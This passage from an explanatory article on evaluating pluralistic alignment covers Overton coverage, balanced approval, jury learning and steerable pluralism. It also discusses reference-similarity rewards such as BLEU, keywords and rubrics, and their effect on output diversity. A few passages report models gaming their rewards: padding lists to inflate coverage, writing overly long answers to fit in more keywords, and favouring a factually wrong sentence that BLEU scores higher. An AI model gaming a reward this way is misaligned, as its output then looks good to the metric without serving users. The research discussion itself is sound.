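Coverage and validity correspond to recall and precision in AmbigQA. If response C added six invented views, its coverage would still be 1, but its validity would fall to 0.5. The evaluator has to merge paraphrases before scoring, or one view could count several times.

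Measuring validity requires a nearly complete list of real views, which is hard to get. A view that 1% of people hold has a 55% chance of being absent from a random sample of 60, and a response that includes it would then seem to contain an invented view. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) also notes that deciding which perspectives are valid is difficult.

### Balanced approval

Stray and colleagues ask whether people on both sides approve of a response. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval from the two sides. Their definition of a politically neutral response has two steps:

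1. Discard any response if another one has higher approval on one side and at least as much on the other.
2. From those that remain, choose the one with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|.

The first step prevents a response that both sides dislike equally from winning.

They tested this on 20 US issues, including gun control and abortion. For each issue, a standard survey question divided people into two sides. The prompts came from Reddit posts, which ranged from neutral questions to strongly partisan ones. Five models answered each prompt normally, and GPT-5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side, like response B. 7,434 people each rated four responses on different issues, without knowing which model had written them.

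The table shows average approval, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing. The last column shows how often each type of response won under the definition.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
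| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The two sides approved of Grok's default responses almost equally, but Grok won no issues because both sides usually preferred some other response. The other four models' default responses were more popular with liberals. People on each side rated the balanced response only about six points lower than a response that argued their own case.

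On every issue, at least one response had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. Stray and colleagues describe this as high approval, but 0.60 is closer to neutral than to agreement. The averages also hide some strong reactions. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. One participant objected to any balance on school vouchers, writing that "there are not two sides of this coin".

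OvertonBench's threshold of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on this scale. The one-sided responses only just reached that level among the people they agreed with, and the balanced response fell short with both sides. The two surveys asked different questions, but Stray and colleagues found that approval correlates strongly with feeling that a response includes one's view. If ratings of representation behave like approval ratings, response B might count as covering neither side while response A covers one, and the maximum OvertonScore of 1.0 may be out of reach for any single response. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the ranking of models was stable under other thresholds, but an evaluator can't infer from this how high a score is possible.

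### Which people, and which sides?

Approval depends on who answers the survey. Because Stray and colleagues average approval within each side, recruiting too many liberals does not by itself bias the result. Recruiting too many moderates on either side probably would, since a committed campaigner may dislike a balanced response much more than a moderate does. All the participants were US residents on one paid survey site, and a response that seems balanced to them could look very one-sided in a country with different gun laws.

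The definition gives both sides equal weight whatever their size. If 61% of people are on one side and 39% on the other, each person on the smaller side has about 1.6 times as much influence. Stray and colleagues defend this as a protection for minorities, which are often less powerful, but accept that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some situations.

Reducing an issue to two sides hides other positions. The people with a mixed view on guns have to choose a side, and the result doesn't show whether they approved. Stray and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to choose k positions so that any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population is represented. With six positions, a group needs about 17% of the population to be guaranteed representation, so the 5% with the mixed view might be left out. An evaluator can include smaller groups by raising k, but a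 response that describes every position eventually becomes too long to use.

### When one side is wrong about the facts

When a question is factual, giving each side a paragraph can make the evidence look more evenly divided than it is. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions such as whether to tax carbon emissions and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing. For factual questions, a good reference answer would be a better standard than balance.

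Most political arguments mix facts with values, so an answer to a values question can still contain factual errors. A paragraph for gun rights might cite an inflated figure for how often people use guns in self-defence. Stray and colleagues expect people on the other side to object to misleading arguments, which would lower approval and push models towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. It would not work if readers can't recognise the false figure, or if both sides believe it. A separate fact check is safer, and it could leave each side's value judgements alone.

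Coverage has the same weakness if a view counts as reasonable just because it is popular. OvertonBench is meant to avoid this problem by using questions that factual knowledge alone can't settle. But participants can still base their views on false beliefs, and a model that corrects such a belief may lose points for not representing those participants.

### Jury learning: whose ratings count

A majority label depends on whom the evaluator recruits. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the evaluator state whose judgement counts:

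1. Collect ratings from people whose relevant characteristics are known.
2. Decide how many seats on a jury each group gets.
3. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item.
4. Fill the seats with randomly drawn raters and average their predicted ratings. Repeat this many times and take the median of the averages.

The approval figures from Stray and colleagues can show how much a jury's makeup matters. Suppose 12 jurors rate GPT-5.4's liberal, conservative and balanced responses, each giving the average rating for their side. With six jurors from each side, the balanced response gets about 0.69 and the two one-sided responses about 0.61. With ten liberals and two conservatives, the liberal response gets 0.70 and narrowly beats the balanced one. The balanced response wins unless one side has at least ten jurors, so on these issues evaluators could disagree widely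 about who should be on the jury and still choose the same response.

The rule for combining ratings also affects the result. If the score is the approval of the less satisfied side, the balanced response scores highest however the evaluator divides the jury seats, as long as both sides have some. An evaluator might also give seats to people with a particular stake, such as gun owners or relatives of shooting victims, but can't use a survey to settle how many each group should get. If the evaluator publishes the jury's composition, others can at least recalculate the result with a different jury.

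The jurors' ratings are predictions, however, and even the best systems in the Learning with Disagreements contest often mispredicted individual ratings. Predictions for a group with few raters in the data will probably be worse. Giving that group more seats gives those errors more influence, while making the group appear to have more say.

### Testing whether a model can be steered

A test of steerable pluralism gives the model a perspective and checks whether its answer fits. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which each item has a question and several responses, labelled by how strongly each expresses different values. The correct choice depends on the values the evaluator asks for, so the same item can have different correct answers for different requests. One response might fit a profile that puts public safety far above individual liberty,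 while a response defending gun rights would fit the opposite profile.

If the perspective belongs to a social group, the evaluator needs data on what its members actually think. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring whether steering brings the model closer to them:

Δ = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

Here D is a distance such as total variation, and a positive Δ means that steering helped. The model that swapped two groups' opinions in their earlier example would fail this test, because steering increases its distance from each group from 0.3 to 0.6, so Δ is −0.3.

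A positive Δ doesn't rule out stereotyping. Suppose 30% of gun owners want stricter gun laws. A model supports stricter laws in 60% of its default answers and in 5% of its answers as a gun owner. Its distance from the real figure falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so Δ is positive, although the model now makes gun owners look almost unanimous in opposing stricter laws. The evaluator should also report the remaining distance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that relies on stereotypes will often show a large difference on them.

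The risk is greater if the benchmark's writers decide what a conservative or a gun owner ought to say, because a model could then get a perfect score by reproducing the writers' stereotypes. Such labels can be unreliable. In Stray and colleagues' data, many participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal–conservative divide.

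Some perspectives may also be hard to get from a model. *POW* (2025) gave models tasks designed to reveal political positions indirectly and found that most of them rarely expressed authoritarian left-wing views or socially liberal right-wing ones. The study couldn't determine whether the models were unable or unwilling to express them. An average steering score can hide this difficulty if the benchmark mostly covers perspectives that models express readily.

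### Where evidence is missing

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that were public by October 14, 2026. Only 29 both addressed one of the three aims and compared models with an identifiable human population. Some of these fit more than one category, so the table has 38 entries.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
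| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The zero for steering towards a whole population depends partly on how the reviewers classified studies, since many steer models towards a value or a persona instead. The two zeros for Overton pluralism are clearer gaps. The four entries in that row are OvertonBench, PluralEval, Yang and colleagues' study of rope uses and fan fiction, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), which trains models with a reward for coverage. Only the first two are benchmarks built around disputed questions. The reviewers don't claim to have found every study, so an empty cell means only that their search found none that qualified.

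To fill the gap, Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group holds or finds defensible. On gun control, this could show whether city and rural residents recognise the same six viewpoints, and whether a response covers one group's views better than the other's. This would be expensive, because giving each of ten groups as many people per question as OvertonBench had across its whole sample would take about 12,000 participants.

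## Using similarity to a reference as a training reward

Developers also use evaluation scores to train models. If the score measures similarity to one reference answer, training makes the model less likely to give other good answers, including ones it could already write.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or a judge gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that it keeps its general abilities. Training then tries to maximise

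average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives to each response before and after training, KL is the divergence from earlier sections, and β is the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best possible result gives response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

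Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and the starting model gives each half the time. The first resembles the reference and gets a reward of 1, while the second gets 0.5. With β = 0.1, the trained model favours the first by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148 to 1, so the second answer's share falls from 50% to 0.7%. If the reward measured only quality, both answers would get the same reward and the split would stay 50/50.

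With this penalty, no answer's probability ever reaches zero, which the same paper describes as avoiding collapse. Users would hardly notice the difference from a collapsed model. If 50 people sent this prompt to the trained model, there would be a 71% chance that they all got the first answer.

With a stronger penalty, training suppresses the second answer less, but it also suppresses bad answers less. The table shows how strongly training favours the higher-reward answer when both start out equally likely.

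| Difference in reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 148 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | about 22,000 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

The formula does not correct for errors in the reward. In the earlier example of the postponed meeting, the sentence with the wrong day scored 0.82 on BLEU with n up to 2, while the correct one scored 0.27. With β = 0.1, a model trained on that score would produce the false sentence about 240 times as often as the correct one.

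*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards one answer, and that the penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The two answers would then split 67/33, which is much less extreme but still uneven for answers of equal quality.

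In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and the model usually has to answer prompts whose references it has never seen, so it learns which kind of answer tends to match. Suppose 60% of references for some type of prompt take one approach and 40% take another, the starting model has the same split, and a match receives a reward of 1. The more common approach then averages a reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and with β = 0.1 the optimal model uses the more common approach 92% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the references word by word, maximises a log score and would ideally keep the 60/40 split.

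### BLEU as a reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU works well on open-ended requests when strong models write the references. This is surprising because BLEU correlated only weakly with people's ratings of chatbot replies in 2016, which made it seem a poor choice of reward for such requests. The paper tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a user's preference between them. BLEU with five references matched the users' preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU matched only 60.9% of the time, so the quality of the reference matters a lot.

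One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. BLEU gave a higher score to the response that had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion, both of which matched the reference. Good responses to detailed instructions often share such features, but a reply to an invitation to the movies has far fewer of them for BLEU to match.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly about writing, for which the starting model's answers had low BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows average scores on four sets of requests, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

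| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, where fine-tuning did best. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs beforehand, also compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model. One preferred the version trained with the reward model in 32.5% of the pairs, and the other in 47.5%. In the rest, they preferred the BLEU version or called a tie.

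The good result may depend on the choice of prompts. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3B Qwen model on other data and tested it on a different mix of benchmarks. Training with BLEU as the reward scored 23.8, below fine-tuning at 26.7 and training with a reward model at 28.8.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether training towards one reference harms creative writing. On creative tasks, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with fine-tuning. This shows that individual responses stayed good, but the test can't detect the loss of other good answers, because a model that wrote the same good story every time could get the same score.

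GRPO could make that loss worse. If half of a group's responses get a reward of 1 and the other half 0.99, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them adjusted rewards of +1 and −1, the same as if the second half had got 0.5. When every response in a group is good, small differences in wording can therefore determine which ones training encourages.

### Keywords and criteria taken from a reference

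A reward can use only the parts of a reference that matter most. Jiang, Wang and colleagues use a language model to pick out key points and the words that express them, which make up about 15% of the text. The reward depends on how many of those words a response contains in the right order, and on programmed checks of features such as length and formatting. This raised the 3B model's average to 31.1 with three references per prompt and 30.7 with one. When the reward counted keywords regardless of order, the score fell to 17.8 because the model wrote very long answers to fit in more keywords.

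Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead used rubrics, which a language model wrote from the reference answers. In the version that worked best, a judge read all the criteria and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
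| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

References clearly helped, both when the judge saw one directly and when a model used one to write the rubric. But HealthBench scores responses against physicians' rubrics, which gives rubric training an advantage. That advantage can't explain the gain in a separate experiment, where training on science rubrics beat training on a judge's plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms on multiple-choice science questions.

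A rubric written from a reference can also reward only one answer when others are acceptable. In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends about 150 as "a prudent approach". The rubric then lists stating a dose of about 150 as an essential criterion. A response that argues for a different cautious dose loses those points, and training makes such responses rarer.

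Developers can use different kinds of reward for different prompts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of maths problems, scored by the final answer, and open-ended requests, scored with their keyword method. It did as well on maths as a model trained only on maths, with twice as many problems, and nearly as well on open-ended requests as a model trained only on those. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a similar finding for a mix of checkable answers and rubrics.

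### Rewarding several viewpoints in one response

If the good answers to a question are different viewpoints, a model can include several of them in one response. Fu and colleagues reward a model for doing this. For each situation in their data, a language model wrote at least five reference viewpoints, and people reviewed most of them. The model in training lists viewpoints and then summarises them for the user. A small similarity model matches the list to the references, using each reference only once.

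The reward gives up to 1.5 for coverage, up to 0.3 for listing distinct viewpoints, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. A response that matches three of five references without repetition gets 1.2 for coverage and 0.3 for distinctness, plus the formatting points. Without the reward for distinctness, responses kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to raise coverage. When distinctness counted as much as coverage, the coverage score on situations with five viewpoints fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

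On new situations from the same dataset, the trained Qwen3 8B scored 47.2 for coverage, compared with 39.2 for GPT-5.4 when asked for multiple perspectives. This test uses the same kind of references as the reward, so it favours the trained model. On OvertonBench, which uses viewpoints that people wrote themselves, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to the trained model's 0.428. Training still improved Qwen3 8B's score there, from 0.337 when it was only prompted for several perspectives.

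Fu and colleagues changed OvertonBench's judge prompt for this test. Under the original prompt, the judge assesses how well the whole response represents a participant's view, which they argue often favours responses that take one side. Under their version, the judge assesses whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view, and is told not to penalise it for including others. They acknowledge that this measures whether a view is included, while the original measures whether a person would feel represented. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the human-based scores in the original study.

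A single response can't cover several endings to a story, because a story can have only one, so variety has to come from different responses to the same prompt.

### Diversity before and after training

Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested whether their keyword reward makes a model repeat itself. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured Self-BLEU, which scores how much each response's wording overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more variety. The model trained with the keyword reward scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for one trained with a reward model and 23.7 for Qwen's official chat version. By this measure, their responses were about equally varied, but Self-BLEU may miss repetition when responses express the same idea in different words.

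Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that kind of repetition. They compared versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. For 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses per prompt, turned the responses into vectors and measured the average distance between the vectors. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the original model's distance, for a version trained to reason step by step and one trained to answer directly.

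| Stage | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on stored responses | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss came from fine-tuning, where the stored responses serve as references. Karouzos and colleagues link the reasoning version's larger loss to the source of its responses, which only two models wrote, while the direct version's came from more sources. If that is right, the problem is less imitation than references that are too similar, since a model that reproduces the spread of its references can be no more varied than they are. But the two versions also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references.

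Models trained with reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning kept 93% of the original diversity. But on story prompts they beat the original model only about half the time, while the fully trained versions won more than 97% of comparisons. Their stories may have stayed varied partly because the models learned little about writing them. The fully trained versions used more varied words than the original model, but their 16 stories amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the original model.

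None of these stages used similarity to a reference as a reinforcement-learning reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) comes closer. It trained a model to write paper abstracts from biomedical examples, without telling it the field. With a fixed judge, the model's reward rose, but its abstracts became more alike and it didn't learn that they should be biomedical. The model learned the field without narrowing to one topic when the judge was continually retrained to tell its abstracts from the examples, probably because a judge can easily spot a model that always writes the same thing. This approach uses the references as a sample of good writing, so no single one is the target.

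### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the rating experiment described earlier, Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar models' responses to open-ended questions are. They had 25 models answer each of 100 questions 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a question was above 0.8, where 1 means identical vectors. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. In the models' metaphors about time, they saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

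A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Responses to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same question should score higher because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore used responses from the original study to compare answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. It found that 20% of these pairs scored above 0.8 when a language model grouped the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering program grouped them.

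These percentages count single pairs, so they aren't directly comparable to the 79%, which counts averages. The closest figure in the original study is 61.2%, the share of same-question pairs that exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different ideas. Some of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but a substantial effect remains.

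Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Many other images appeared less often, and some responses offered several metaphors. In the original study's data, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaver's only 3.3%. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the newer responses are still very concentrated on one image.

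Neither study has a human baseline, so we don't know whether people's answers would be more varied. Many people might also compare time to a river, since the comparison is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

Neither study shows that reference-based rewards cause the similarity. Jiang and colleagues write that the causes "remain unclear" and suggest shared training data or training on other models' output as possible causes. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's writing in ways that don't come from the reference. After training with BLEU, Chang and colleagues' larger Qwen model began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", a word that appeared in under 1% of its references. When trained instead with the reward model, which used no references, it began 35% with "Sure!".

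A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts with three different rewards: similarity to a single reference, similarity to several references that express different ideas, and a reward that uses no reference. Researchers could then sample many responses from each copy and from the original model, and count the distinct ideas in them. Human answers to the same prompts, collected under supervision, would show how much variety to expect.
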